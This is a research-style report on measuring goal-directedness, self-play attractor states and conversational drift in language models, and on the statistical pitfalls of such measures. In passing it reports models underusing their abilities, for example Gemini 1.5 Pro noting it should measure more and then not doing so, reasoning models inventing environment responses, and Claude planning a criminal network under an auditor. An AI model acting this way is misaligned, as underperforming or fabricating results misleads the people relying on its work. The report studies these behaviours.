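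Scoring a language model against the text it outputs would not be very informative. If the set of possible goals is rich enough, any system that always acts the same way in the same situation counts as perfectly directed towards its own actions. This is a problem for research on conversational states, because the tone of a model's replies is part of the text it outputs. The goal being tested needs to include something the model doesn't write, such as the other person's mood.

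### How much of its ability a model uses

A low MEG score could mean that the mouse doesn't care about the cheese or that it has a poor sense of smell. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate these by measuring how far a model uses the capabilities it has towards a given goal:

GD = (E[*R*] − E[*R*₀]) / (E[*R*\*] − E[*R*₀]).

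*R* is the model's score on the task, *R*₀ is the score from choosing actions at random, and *R*\* is the best score available to an agent with the same relevant capabilities. A model that uses its capabilities fully gets 1, and one that does no better than chance gets 0. A result above 1 means the experimenter underestimated the model's capabilities.

For example, suppose a model must build the tallest possible tower of two from four blocks with random heights between 5 and 10 cm. A random pair averages 15 cm, and the best pair averages 17 cm. If the model measures well enough to average 16.8 cm when it tries, but its towers average only 16.2 cm, its goal-directedness is (16.2 − 15)/(16.8 − 15) = 0.67. A second model that also averages 16.2 cm, but measures too poorly to do any better, scores 1.

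Everitt and colleagues used blocks like these. A model could measure a block as often as it liked, but each reading had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. To find *R*\*, they first gave the model each part of the task separately, such as estimating the height of one block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated an agent that made errors of the same size but always acted on its best estimates. There were four main tasks:

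- *Information gathering:* measure the blocks and build the tallest tower of two.
- *Cognitive effort:* given the heights, divide the blocks into two towers that are as equal as possible.
- *Plan and execute:* build the two equal towers move by move, with a 20% chance that a random move replaces the chosen one and a 20% chance of a distracting passage from Wikipedia.
- *Combined:* do the same without knowing the heights in advance.

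In March and April 2025, they tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They ran each task 30 times with three blocks, 30 times with four and 30 times with five. They also tried models that reason at length before answering, but these often invented the environment's responses, which made systematic evaluation difficult.

Most models did not use their capabilities fully. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and the models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them.

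A long transcript might have made the models worse at measuring. To check this, Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the parts of the task one by one in a single conversation. The models generally did better than when they had to manage the whole task themselves, so transcript length can't be the full explanation.

The falling-tower task is the most relevant experiment for conversational states because it directly tests whether a model restores a state after a disturbance. The model had to build a tower of 15 blocks, but the tower collapsed at a certain height, and the model could then rebuild it or give up. Each model's average tower height matched its ranking on the main tasks, except for the Gemini models, which made up three of the eight tested.

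Rebuilding the tower shows persistence but is weaker evidence of active maintenance than it looks. The prompt still contained the goal and the transcript was full of stacking moves, so a model that merely continued the transcript would also have kept stacking. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with counting measurements, because models sometimes get stuck repeating the same output. A better test would remove a few blocks after the collapse and leave some bricks of another shape nearby, so that the model could restore the tower only by changing its method.

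They also tried to change the model's motivation. In the information-gathering task, they used the system prompt to tell Gemini 2.0 Flash either to "really go for it" or that its answer didn't matter. Encouragement improved performance and discouragement reduced it, especially with five blocks, but even the encouraged model fell far short of what its capabilities allowed. Psychologists distinguish goal-directed behaviour from habit partly by whether it changes when the outcome loses its value, so the discouraging prompt resembles a test for habit. However, a model could read that prompt as permission to do less work, in which case the result shows only that the model follows instructions.

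Nobody seems to have repeated these experiments on newer models, so the scores may not hold for current ones. The closest later work, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), uses a different task, finding a route through a grid. Newer models can also do well on single steps and badly on whole tasks. In *EVM-QuestBench* (2026), a test of writing code for blockchain transactions, Claude Haiku 4.5 was reasonably good at single actions but completed only 13 of 45 multi-step tasks, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 41 on average. *EVM-QuestBench* offers another explanation for this kind of gap, which is that Haiku lacked an ability that multi-step work requires. That explanation is less likely to apply to Everitt and colleagues' results, because their logs show that the models nearly always had the right idea of how to combine the steps.

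### The case against an objective measure

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no measure of this kind can be objective. Their argument has roughly five premises:

1. Behavioural measures compare what a system does with what would best serve the goal. If every action serves it equally well, pursuing the goal looks the same as acting at random. This happens if there is no cheese in the grid, or if a black hole will swallow the mouse whichever way it goes.
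2. Goals have no single correct description. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and we can always make the description more specific.
3. The usual causal diagrams model one agent in a world that doesn't react to it strategically. When two mice watch each other, the best move for each depends on the other, and the calculation quickly becomes intractable. Researchers can simplify it only by adding assumptions, for example about whether the mice cooperate.
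4. Looking inside the system doesn't solve the problem. Very different mechanisms can pursue the same goal, and part of the goal may lie outside the system. A mouse may be looking only for something yellow when what it is really after is cheese.
5. On Dennett's view, which the behavioural measures adopt, several ascriptions of goals can be valid at once if each predicts well in its own context.

They conclude that a score describes how well a formal model fits a system, not a property the system has independently of the model. They accept that such scores can be useful if researchers make the assumptions clear, but would prefer to study how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations.

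The first premise poses little problem, and Rajcic and Søgaard themselves think such cases would be easy to deal with. MacDermott and colleagues prove that their score is 0 whenever the system cannot affect the outcome, and interpret a low score as a lack of evidence for a goal.

For the fourth premise, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance, though they concede that the classifier may be at fault. Reading a goal from raw weights is also very different from reading it from a running model's activations, so the experiment hardly counts against probes of activations.

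The second and fifth premises are more serious, but they count mainly against a single absolute score. We can still state two hypotheses in advance and see which better predicts the result of a new intervention. Suppose the first is that the model maintains calm and the second is that it habitually apologises to angry people. We let it talk to a partner who gets angrier when it apologises. The chance that the model is still apologising after several turns is 20% under the first hypothesis and 90% under the second. If it is still apologising in 3 of 10 conversations, that result is (0.2/0.9)³ × (0.8/0.1)⁷, or about 23,000, times as probable under the first hypothesis as under the second. We chose the hypotheses, but anyone who accepts these predictions will get the same ratio.

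This comparison could settle some of Rajcic and Søgaard's own questions about the mouse. They ask whether it would run after a new piece of cheese that replaced the old one, and an experimenter could replace the cheese and see. If two descriptions of a goal predict the same results for every intervention we could make, we lose little by not choosing between them. The comparison is limited because a third hypothesis that nobody thought of might predict better than either.

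Their third premise applies directly to self-play, where two instances of a model respond to each other. A scripted partner that follows a fixed rule avoids this difficulty but makes the conversation less natural.

### Desires that last for one conversation

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, ask whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. According to interpretationism, a system's desires are the goals that its actions promote, and its beliefs are what would have to be true for those actions to succeed. An intention is then something like the current plan, such as the list of steps that a coding agent writes and follows. A rival view, representationalism, also requires internal states that represent these things and play the right part in producing the system's behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein find strong evidence that language models represent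 the world internally, but regard it as an open question whether the models have robust dispositions to act.

Coding agents pursue objectives over many steps and revise their plans when something fails, which looks like acting on desires. But the user sets the objective in a prompt, and the agent starts each session without memories of earlier ones. Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability the most serious problem, because a slight change in wording can make a model behave very differently.

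Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two replies. The first is that each session creates a different agent with its own desires, so a model playing chess wants to win and has no interest in the poem it wrote yesterday. On this view, a desire for calm that existed only within the garden conversation would still be a desire. The second is that the varied behaviour comes from one stable goal, such as pleasing the user. Calm would then be only a means to that goal, and the user who enjoys arguing would be a good test of this. They also call for research into whether models form plans that survive a range of perturbations.

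### When nobody assigned the goal

In the block experiments, the prompt stated the goal, and the height of the tower measured the model's success. In the garden conversation, nobody told the model to keep things calm. Everitt and colleagues note that their method measures directedness only towards the goal in the prompt, not towards goals that came from training.

So the experimenter has to guess the goal. When the goal is unknown, a version of MacDermott and colleagues' measure searches a set of possible utility functions for the one that best predicts the behaviour. But the more candidates we try, the more likely one is to fit a limited set of transcripts by chance. It would be safer to choose the candidate using one set of conversations and test it on others with new disturbances.

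The best policy is also unclear. To apply Everitt and colleagues' formula, we could estimate *R*\* by telling the model to keep the user calm and seeing how well it does, but the same behaviour would then score differently depending on the instruction and the baseline. Suppose calmness averages 0.6 without the instruction and 0.7 with it. If the baseline is a set of neutral replies that give a calmness of 0.4, the model scores 0.2/0.3 = 0.67. If the baseline is words chosen at random, which would be gibberish and probably give a calmness of about 0.1, the score rises to 0.5/0.6 = 0.83. If the model could have reached 0.8 with a better instruction, the score against neutral replies falls to 0.5.

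Even a perfect estimate of *R*\* might be misleading, because the calmest conversation is not necessarily a good one. A model could keep a gardener very calm by agreeing that clay soil needs no compost. If it disagrees and the gardener gets annoyed, it may still have calm as a goal but give accuracy priority.

The approach of Kenton and colleagues avoids much of this, since in its simplest form it only requires comparing the model's behaviour before and after a change in the effect of its replies. With the scripted partner, we can make that change by switching its scoring rule from apologies to practical advice. A model that maintains calm should then come to prefer practical advice. As a control, we can replay the same partner's messages to a fresh copy of the model, so that its replies no longer affect what the partner writes. The fresh copy has no reason to prefer either kind of reply,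 so if it also drifts towards practical advice, the partner's words are enough to cause the drift, whether or not the advice works. The partner's messages would have to be vague enough to make sense after any reply, or the model might notice that its replies have no effect.

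## Conversations left to run without interference

Researchers can look for a goal that nobody assigned by giving a model no task and seeing where its conversations go. They usually do this with self-play. The best-known result comes from the system card for Claude Opus 4, the developer's report on the new model's abilities and risks.

### The "spiritual bliss" state in Claude Opus 4

In that card, from May 2025, Anthropic describes connecting two instances of the model with minimal prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In 90–100% of the conversations, the instances quickly turned to consciousness or their own existence. They then moved from philosophy to thanking each other profusely. By turn 30, most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, strings of emoji, or nearly blank messages. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state, and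 reported that it had emerged without intentional training and that it had observed no comparable state.

Later accounts tend to inflate the share of conversations that reach the spiritual bliss state. The forum post *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state* puts it at about 100%, and Ko and Geiping put it at more than 90%. Anthropic's figure of 90–100% is for talk about consciousness, which came early in the conversations, and for the spiritual themes Anthropic says only "most".

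Anthropic also counted words and emoji in 200 conversations of 30 turns each. "Consciousness" appeared in all 200, an average of 96 times each, and "eternal" in all but one. Emoji use varied more. The most common emoji appeared in 65.5% of conversations and the folded hands in 42.5%. The spiral appeared about 3,000 times in total, an average of 15 per conversation, but 2,725 of those were in a single conversation. Nearly all the conversations therefore shared this vocabulary, but the often-quoted extreme endings came from a minority of them.

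These conversations all began with much the same invitation to do anything. Telling a model that it is free may itself prompt it to talk about what it is. Anthropic's automated alignment tests are better evidence that a model can reach the bliss state from many different starting points, because they gave the model a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one. It still entered the bliss state within 50 turns in about 13% of interactions. In one example, an automated auditor was trying to elicit dangerous behaviour, and Claude went from planning a criminal network to writing Buddhist phrases about a gateless gate.

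The earlier auditor may have been a Claude model, since the one in Anthropic's *Claude 4 1 System Card*, which covers the next model, Claude Opus 4.1, was built on Claude Opus 4. If so, it may have joined in where a human would have objected. For the later card, Anthropic collected 1,160 simulated interactions with each of three models, 24 to 64 turns long, and found spiritual declarations rare with all three, including Opus 4. This result isn't directly comparable with the 13%, because Anthropic had changed the scenarios and was now averaging scores instead of counting the conversations that reached the state.

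### How the ending changed between models

For the Claude Mythos Preview system card (April 2026), Anthropic repeated the experiment on several generations of Claude. For each model, it ran 200 conversations of 30 turns, starting from different phrasings of "You may act freely in this open-ended context". It recorded each conversation's main topic, how it ended, and how long it stayed substantive before degrading into repetition or noise.

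| Model | Most common topic | Typical ending |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Consciousness | Celebratory affirmations and cosmic symbols (32%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The performative side of the exchange (46%) | Single-emoji messages (57%) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Uncertainty about its own experience (50%) | Circular talk about being unable to finish (55%) |

The bliss ending disappeared from the 4.5 generation onwards. Consciousness was the main topic in 72% of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations, but in fewer than 5% of those of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Opus 4.1 used an average of 1,306 emoji per conversation, compared with 37 for Mythos Preview and 0.2 for Opus 4.5.

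Every model had the same set-up, so the differences between endings must come mainly from the weights. This is evidence that continuation didn't bring the conversations to these states, since the opening prompt contained no cosmic symbols to continue. Continuation could still explain why they stayed there once the transcript was full of emoji.

The way Mythos Preview's conversations end could reflect either a failed attempt to reach a target or a habit of answering each farewell politely. In one conversation, two instances wrote a sonnet together and then tried to stop. They said goodbye, exchanged handshake emoji, and promised to let the next symbol be the last word, but carried on. They varied their methods, as active maintenance requires. But the software required another message on every turn, so neither instance could end the conversation, and the habit alone would have produced much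 the same transcript.

*Attractor States in Model-to-Model Conversation*, a write-up of a weekend's experiments, describes two connected Claude instances that also kept saying goodbye. Anthropic saw little sign of direction in any of the models. Some pairs started by inventing a small task to do together but dropped it within a few turns.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has no section on self-interactions, and neither do the cards Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4.8, Mythos 5 and Opus 5 between May and July 2026. So we can't tell from these cards whether later models still get stuck in farewells.

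### Debates between the same and different models

All of these conversations were between copies of Claude, and nearly all began with a prompt about freedom. Ko and Geiping used a wider range of models and more ordinary subjects. They had two models debate each of 20 topics, such as the death penalty, school uniforms and Pokémon GO, for 20 turns, with one model arguing for and the other against. Every debate on a topic opened with the same neutral message. Eight models debated themselves (Claude Opus for only 10 turns, because of cost), and seven of them also debated other models, in 17 pairings.

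Ko and Geiping subtracted the topic average from the 384 numbers that represent each reply. The remainder mostly reflected how a model was talking rather than what it was talking about. The self-play debates started close together and moved apart over the 20 turns, each model towards its own region.

Ko and Geiping used a basin separation score to measure how distinct each model's final replies were. The score is the average squared distance between a model's final replies and those of the nearest other model, divided by the spread of the model's own final replies. It was above 1 for every model, which they took as a sign that each model has its own basin.

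Unfortunately, the score could not have come out below 1. Let *μ* be the centre of a model's endings and *W* their spread, meaning their average squared distance from *μ*. The average squared distance from any point *b* to those endings is then |*b* − *μ*|² + *W*. If we average this over all the rival's endings and write *D* for their average squared distance from *μ*, the score is

(*D* + *W*)/*W* = 1 + *D*/*W*.

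Two models with identical endings would have *D* = *W* and would score 2. Gemini Flash scored 4.08, Qwen 3.5 2.39, Claude Haiku 2.31 and GPT-4o mini 2.05, while Claude Opus, GPT-4.1 nano, Grok 4.1 and Nemotron scored between 1.50 and 1.84. A model that scores below 2 may still have distinct endings. For all four models below 2, the nearest other model was Gemini Flash, whose endings form a tight cluster, and a tight cluster can sit near the middle of a loose one and remain distinct from it.

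Another measure, the silhouette score, compares how close each ending is to others from the same model and to those from different models. It runs from −1 to 1, and here it was 0.066. Randomly relabelling the endings almost never produced a score as high, so the models' endings do differ, but only weakly by this measure.

An attractor should also bring conversations on different topics closer together. Ko and Geiping compared the spread across topics on the first and last turns. It shrank for only three of the eight models (Gemini Flash, GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5), and for Claude Opus it grew to more than two and a half times its initial size. But the first-turn figure is identical for six of the models, presumably because it was measured from the shared opening message. A fairer comparison would start with the models' own early replies.

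The controls for role and random seed are more persuasive. Conversations still separated by model when both speakers were neutral "discussants" instead of opponents, so the debating roles alone did not produce the regions. Ko and Geiping also ran some debates with three random seeds each, and the endings fell in comparable regions. This begins to address the *stochastic floor*, which is how often two undisturbed runs of the same conversation end differently through random sampling alone, but three seeds for a selection of debates are too few to estimate it well.

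Two groups using very different prompts also found that Claude Haiku 4.5 was unusually inclined to discuss the conversation itself, which is good evidence that this tendency comes from the weights. Ko and Geiping used a language model to rate the replies for various traits. On a scale from 0 to 1, Haiku 4.5 scored 0.33 for comments about the conversation itself, and the next highest model scored 0.12. In Anthropic's undirected conversations, Haiku 4.5 was the only Claude model that mostly discussed the conversation itself, which it did in half of them.

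### What a different partner does to a conversation

An insult arrives once, and its effect may fade. A partner with a different manner writes every other message in that manner, so its influence continues for the whole conversation. The influence is also mild, since each message is an ordinary contribution to the debate. It is like a steady breeze on the marble in the bowl. The marble comes to rest slightly up the side, and we can measure how far it moved.

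Ko and Geiping's measure of this is *pull*. Let *s*<sub>A</sub> and *s*<sub>B</sub> be the endings of models A and B in self-play on a topic, and *m* the ending of A when it debates B. Then

pull on A = (*m* − *s*<sub>A</sub>) · (*s*<sub>B</sub> − *s*<sub>A</sub>) / |*s*<sub>B</sub> − *s*<sub>A</sub>|².

A pull of 0 on A means that A moved no closer to its partner's usual ending, and a pull of 1 means that A moved the full distance along the line from its own usual ending to its partner's. The *dominance* of A over B is the pull on B minus the pull on A.

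GPT-4.1 nano had the highest pull, 0.67, but it debated only one other model, so its figure may reflect that partner. Claude Haiku had the lowest, 0.27. Haiku's dominance was 0.54 over Nemotron, 0.51 over GPT-4o mini, 0.48 over Gemini Flash, 0.26 over Grok and only 0.04 over Qwen, which is indistinguishable from zero. On average, the final replies of two different models were 24% closer together than in self-play. The pairing of Qwen and Grok appears twice, in opposite orders, and Qwen's dominance was about 0.25 both times, so the measure seems reasonably repeatable.

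But pull can be positive even if the partner has no influence. For example, if endings are points on a map, model A might usually end near (0, 0), but its one recorded self-play debate on a topic happened to end at (0, 3), and B's ended at (4, 0). If A debates again and ends at its usual (0, 0), it has moved by (0, −3), while the vector from its recorded ending to B's is (4, −3). The pull is 9/25 = 0.36, although A has only returned to its usual ending. The pull would be the same if A's recorded debate had ended at (0, −3).

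How much this matters depends on how much a model's endings vary from run to run. Nano and Nemotron had the highest pulls, but their endings also varied the most across topics among the seven models, so they may be less malleable than they appear. Haiku's endings also varied widely, which makes its low pull more impressive. Gemini Flash's endings varied the least, yet it still had a pull of 0.54, so its partners probably did influence it. Ko and Geiping could check this by computing the pull with a second self-play debate in place of the mixed one. They made a similar correction for sideways movement, away from the line between the two endings, and found that most of it was ordinary variation between topics.

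The trait ratings don't have this problem, because they are averages over all turns. They also show that models influenced their partners. Haiku's partners commented on the conversation more than they did in self-play, and the partners of GPT-4o mini and Qwen became more flattering.

Resistance to a partner is not the same as active maintenance. Suppose that on some scale, A's habitual manner is 0 and B's is 1. Each of A's replies is 70% its own habit and 30% the manner of B's last message, while B's replies are 40% habit and 60% A's manner. The conversation settles with

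*x* = 0.3*y* and *y* = 0.4 + 0.6*x*,

which gives *x* = 0.15 and *y* = 0.49. A has moved 0.15 towards B, and B has moved 0.51 towards A, a dominance of 0.37. Differences of the size that Ko and Geiping found can therefore come from fixed habits, with neither model registering that it has departed from anything.

Haiku would also fail Powers's rule. If we suppose that an unresisting model would go all the way to its partner's usual ending, a controlled variable should move at most a tenth of that distance, and Haiku moved about a quarter. The experiment is also a weaker test than this comparison implies, because the partner isn't an independent disturbance. The partner responds to Haiku, so a yielding partner pushes less hard as the debate goes on.

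### What the prompts and the chat format contribute

A chat template, the format that marks who wrote each message, has places for a user and an assistant but usually none for a second assistant. In self-play, each instance therefore receives its partner's messages as if a user had written them, and responds with the encouragement it would give a user. Some of the mutual gratitude in the bliss conversations may come from this.

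*Attractor States in Model-to-Model Conversation* describes a weekend experiment in which two Claudes talked to each other, both with the same system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. They would either argue about which was the real Claude or realise that a program had connected them and start greeting its human operator. These conversations were largely about the set-up, so we can't assume that they show what a model does when left to itself.

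In an unusual prompt, Ko and Geiping told each model that it "intrinsically" believed its assigned viewpoint, placed it in a lively online forum, and instructed it not to finish the other speaker's interrupted thoughts. The neutral roles removed the assigned belief but kept the forum. It would be useful to repeat the debates in other formats, for example by putting the whole discussion in a single user message and asking the model to write the next contribution.

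Ko and Geiping also mention a forum post by Bricknell (2026), who mapped DeepSeek-V3's endings and found that they formed several distinct clusters, predictable from the starting conversation. If so, it may be a mistake to look for a single attractor in a model. When a model has several basins, the ending depends on the starting point, and with few starting points this dependence is hard to distinguish from continuation.

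### Why the conversations converge

Jake Eaton, interviewing Bowman and Fish in *Claude Finds God* (2025), described the bliss conversations as converging "in some sort of feedback loop". The blogger Scott Alexander proposed such a mechanism the same year. As Ko and Geiping summarise it, each instance reflects its partner's positive tendencies in a slightly stronger form, and the effect compounds.

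We can write a simple version of the amplification account. Let *x* be the level of spiritual feeling in a message, from 0 to 1. Each reply amplifies the previous one, but by less as it runs out of room:

*x*(next) = *x* + *g* *x*(1 − *x*).

With *g* = 0.3, a conversation that starts at 0.05 reaches 0.45 after ten messages and 0.96 after twenty. If something then lowers it to 0.8, the next three messages bring it to 0.85, 0.89 and 0.92. The same amplification that first raised it causes this recovery, and nothing measures how far the conversation is from 1. The recovery still looks like the work of a controller with a target of 1, because close to 1 each message removes about 30% of the remaining gap.

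This account predicts that models with different initial leanings will end in different places, as the generations of Claude did, and that a partner who doesn't share the leaning will slow or stop the process. Ko and Geiping's debates provide some support for amplification. Agreement rose from 0.28 in the first few turns to 0.69 in the last few, on a scale from −1 to 1, even though most of the speakers had instructions to disagree. Expressions of positive feeling also rose, and hedging declined. But the opinions reported by models without an assigned side settled at a moderate level, which differed between models, instead of becoming increasingly extreme. The process may therefore amplify the models' manner more than their opinions.

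Amplification doesn't seem to need a second model. In another part of the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic describes a user who sends nothing but "hi". After about seven puzzled turns, the model usually began a story or a series of fun facts, and escalated it over 50 to 100 turns into an epic with recurring characters. The user added nothing new, so the model must have been building on its own earlier messages. Sometimes it tried to get the user to write something else, which could look like an attempt to correct the conversation. At other times it invited the next "hi", so it had no consistent target.

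If the model instead prefers the bliss state, we would expect it to steer there from unrelated topics, resist a partner who wants to talk about something else, and stay when it could leave. The 13% of task conversations loosely fit the first prediction, but the other 87% don't. On the third, instances of Opus 4 that could end the conversation usually did so before the spiritual stage. This evidence makes the preference account less convincing than amplification, but hardly anyone has tested the second prediction directly, and a weak preference might appear only when the model has nothing else to do.

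The state may be what remains when a model runs out of things to say. If so, long conversations without new material should decay into repetition whatever they were about, and a fresh subject should revive them. The first prediction fits the evidence well. A collapse into emoji was the most common ending across the Claude models, and the epics that began with "hi" eventually shrank to single emoji too. Ko and Geiping cite a related finding by Wang and colleagues (2025) that a model repeatedly paraphrasing its own output ended up alternating between two versions of the text. Breakdown doesn't explain why Opus 4 went through gratitude and cosmic unity first, or why one generation decayed into infinity symbols and another into polite farewells. Amplification may explain the content of the middle phase, and breakdown may explain why so little content remained at the end.

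### Designing a more informative free run

Active maintenance implies that the model detects departures from a target state, but an undisturbed conversation may contain no departures once it has reached that state. If conversations with different starting points, such as tax advice, a quarrel and a chess game, all ended in the same state, continuation could not explain how they got there, but the result would still fit both passive attraction and active maintenance.

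An experimenter could create a departure by changing the partner midway. Haiku could debate Gemini Flash for ten turns and then, without notice, a second Haiku, while the experimenter measures how quickly the first Haiku's manner returns to normal. A control conversation would keep Gemini Flash throughout. The amplification rule above also predicts a quick return, so the experiment would still need to block the usual way of getting there. For the bliss conversations, this could mean forbidding gratitude, Sanskrit and emoji from the start. A pair with a general tendency to amplify would probably escalate something else, such as jokes, whereas a pair aiming at a sense of unity should find other ways to express it.

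## Turn-by-turn measurements of drift and recovery

A free run may contain nothing to correct, but long working conversations often depart from their original state. The user may ask for something that conflicts with the original task, or the replies may grow longer and change in tone. Researchers who study this *drift* score every turn, usually from the text and sometimes from the model's activations, to see whether a departure grows, levels off or shrinks. A shrinking departure looks like active maintenance, but the scores can show the same pattern without any correction.

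### Divergence from a reference model

A common expectation is that drift accumulates as a conversation gets longer. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, found that it levelled off instead. At each turn, they compared a test model with a reference model, GPT-4.1, which had the original goal and the same conversation so far. If *q*(*y*) is the probability that the test model gives to the next token *y*, and *p*(*y*) is the reference model's probability, the divergence is

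*D* = Σ<sub>*y*</sub> *q*(*y*) log(*q*(*y*)/*p*(*y*)).

It is zero when the two models agree exactly, and it grows as the test model favours tokens that the reference model considers unlikely.

Dongre and colleagues ran two tasks, each with and without reminders of the goal at two fixed turns. In one, a model had to rewrite a passage eight times as exactly three bullet points, in a formal academic tone and in 100 to 200 words. From the second turn on, the user added conflicting requests, such as a slightly more conversational style and then a personal anecdote. In the other task, based on the τ-bench benchmark, the test model played a customer with a goal such as exchanging a keyboard or booking a direct flight.

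Divergence did not keep growing in either task. In τ-bench, the reminders lowered average divergence by 6–12% and raised a judge model's ratings of how well the customer kept to its role and goal by 16–27%, but it was the experimenters who made these corrections. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B exceeded its word limit at turns 2 and 3 and kept to it again at turn 4, when a reminder repeated the limit. This recovery is expected under all three explanations, because the reminder puts the goal back into the most recent text.

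*D* could also stay low while the formal tone disappeared, because the reference model reads the same transcript as the test model and both could become chatty together.

To see whether conversations return to a level of their own accord, Dongre and colleagues fitted a line to the changes in *D*:

*D*(*t*+1) − *D*(*t*) = *a* + *bD*(*t*) + noise.

Dongre and colleagues interpreted a negative slope *b* as a restoring force and estimated the equilibrium as −*a*/*b*, the value where the expected change is zero. Every slope was negative. With reminders, the estimated equilibrium of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 20.4 to 17.6. They describe a consistent downward shift, although the estimate for Llama-3.1-70B rose from 14.8 to 15.7.

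### What a negative slope shows

Suppose we roll a die many times and analyse the results in the same way. The average roll is 3.5, so the next roll is on average 2.5 lower after a 6 and 2.5 higher after a 1. The line has a slope of −1 and crosses zero at 3.5, even though no force pulls the die back to 3.5.

The same happens whenever *D* is independent noise around a mean *μ*. Then *D*(*t*+1) = *μ* + noise, and subtracting *D*(*t*) from both sides gives

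*D*(*t*+1) − *D*(*t*) = *μ* − *D*(*t*) + noise,

so *a* = *μ* and *b* = −1. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Chiolero, Paradis and colleagues (2013), in *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable*, mention drug trials in which blood pressure fell most in the patients who started with the highest readings. Doctors concluded that the drugs were more potent in those patients, but the pattern disappeared under a suitable analysis.

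Chiolero and colleagues also note that when two measurements are independent and have equal variance, the first measurement correlates with the change at −1/√2, or about −0.71. A line predicting the change from the first measurement then explains half the variation in the changes. The lines that Dongre and colleagues fitted explain between 28% and 72% of it, and 53% on average. Dongre and colleagues also cite rank correlations below −0.7 as support for a restoring force, but independent noise would give correlations of about that size, and two of their six are weaker, at −0.32 and −0.54.

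Successive turns of a conversation are probably not independent, so let a fraction *φ* of each deviation carry over to the next turn:

*D*(*t*+1) = *c* + *φD*(*t*) + noise.

Subtracting *D*(*t*) again gives a slope of *φ* − 1, which is −0.4 if *φ* = 0.6. With *c* = 6, the mean is 6/0.4 = 15. If something raises *D* to 25, its deviation from the mean shrinks from 10 to 6, 3.6 and then 2.2 over the next three turns. The deviation halves every log 0.5/log 0.6, or about 1.4, turns.

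This is the equation given for passive attraction at the start of this report, with noise added. The simplest form of active maintenance leads to the same equation, so the slope measures how quickly deviations fade, whatever the cause. In a long series, a slope between −2 and 0 shows that the series is stationary, meaning it keeps fluctuating around the same level by about the same amount, but it doesn't show that anything corrects the deviations.

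Adding 1 to each of Dongre and colleagues' slopes gives the corresponding *φ*:

| Model | Reminders | Slope | *φ* | Estimated equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | No | −0.96 | 0.04 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | −1.25 | −0.25 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | No | −1.05 | −0.05 | 14.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Yes | −1.01 | −0.01 | 15.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | −1.43 | −0.43 | 20.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | −2.44 | −1.44 | 17.6 |

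In three of the six rows, *φ* is within 0.05 of zero, so the divergence at one turn has almost no linear relation to the divergence at the next. The GPT-4.1 rows are a useful control because they compare the reference model with itself. The fluctuations in *D* in those rows can hardly be drift, but the analysis still finds a restoring force.

In the last row, *φ* = −1.44, so a deviation of 1 becomes −1.44, then 2.07, then −2.99. The fall from 20.4 to 17.6 therefore depends on a fitted line under which conversations would swing further and further from 17.6. The regression has no term for the reminders, which may have caused this value of *φ* by pushing *D* down at turns 3 and 6 and letting it climb in between.

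### Noisy scores and short conversations

Measurement error makes recovery look faster than it is. Schuurman, Houtveen and Hamaker (2015), in *Incorporating measurement error in n = 1 psychological autoregressive modeling*, distinguish random influences that carry over to later measurements from errors that affect only one. In a conversation, a sarcastic reply stays in the transcript and may make the next one more sarcastic, but if a judge model wrongly scores a friendly reply as sarcastic, the error doesn't affect later replies. An unusually high sarcasm score is partly due to scoring error that doesn't carry over to the next turn, so the score tends to fall even if the conversation hasn't changed.

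If measurement error makes up a fraction *λ* of the variance in the scores, the estimated *φ* is (1 − *λ*) times the true value. With *φ* = 0.6 and *λ* = 0.4, the estimate is 0.36. The estimated slope is −0.64 instead of −0.4, and the half-life appears to be 0.7 turns instead of 1.4. Error this large is realistic, at least for people. In daily mood ratings from eight women, Schuurman and colleagues attributed 30–50% of the variance to measurement error, depending on the woman.

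Chiolero and colleagues describe a correction, (*b* + *λ*)/(1 − *λ*), which here gives (−0.64 + 0.4)/0.6 = −0.4, the true slope. It requires an estimate of *λ*, and drift researchers could get at least a lower bound on *λ* by having the judge score the same replies several times.

Short conversations bias the estimate in the same direction. Krone, Albers and Timmerman (2015), in *A comparative simulation study of AR(1) estimators in short time series*, report that one common estimator of *φ* is too low by about (1 + 4*φ*)/*T* when there are *T* time points. For *φ* = 0.6 and eight turns, the error is about 0.43, so a slope of −0.4 would be estimated as about −0.83. Ordinary regression, which Dongre and colleagues used, is usually less biased. But Krone and colleagues found that every method did poorly with ten time points, and they cite advice to use at least 50.

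Dongre and colleagues probably fitted each line to seven points. Their rank correlations are all multiples of 1/28, as they must be with seven pairs, and eight turns give seven turn-to-turn changes. In a series that short, even a random walk, which has no level to return to, will usually give a negative slope, so these slopes don't even show that the divergence was stationary.

Ecologists have argued for decades about the same problem. Animal numbers often fall after a peak, which might mean that crowding limits growth, or only that the peak was a chance event. *Weak evidence of density dependent population regulation* (Gebreyohannes and Houlahan, 2024) therefore compared models by how well they predicted the next year's numbers, using more than 16,000 populations in 14 datasets. No model with a crowding effect predicted significantly better than both models without one in any dataset.

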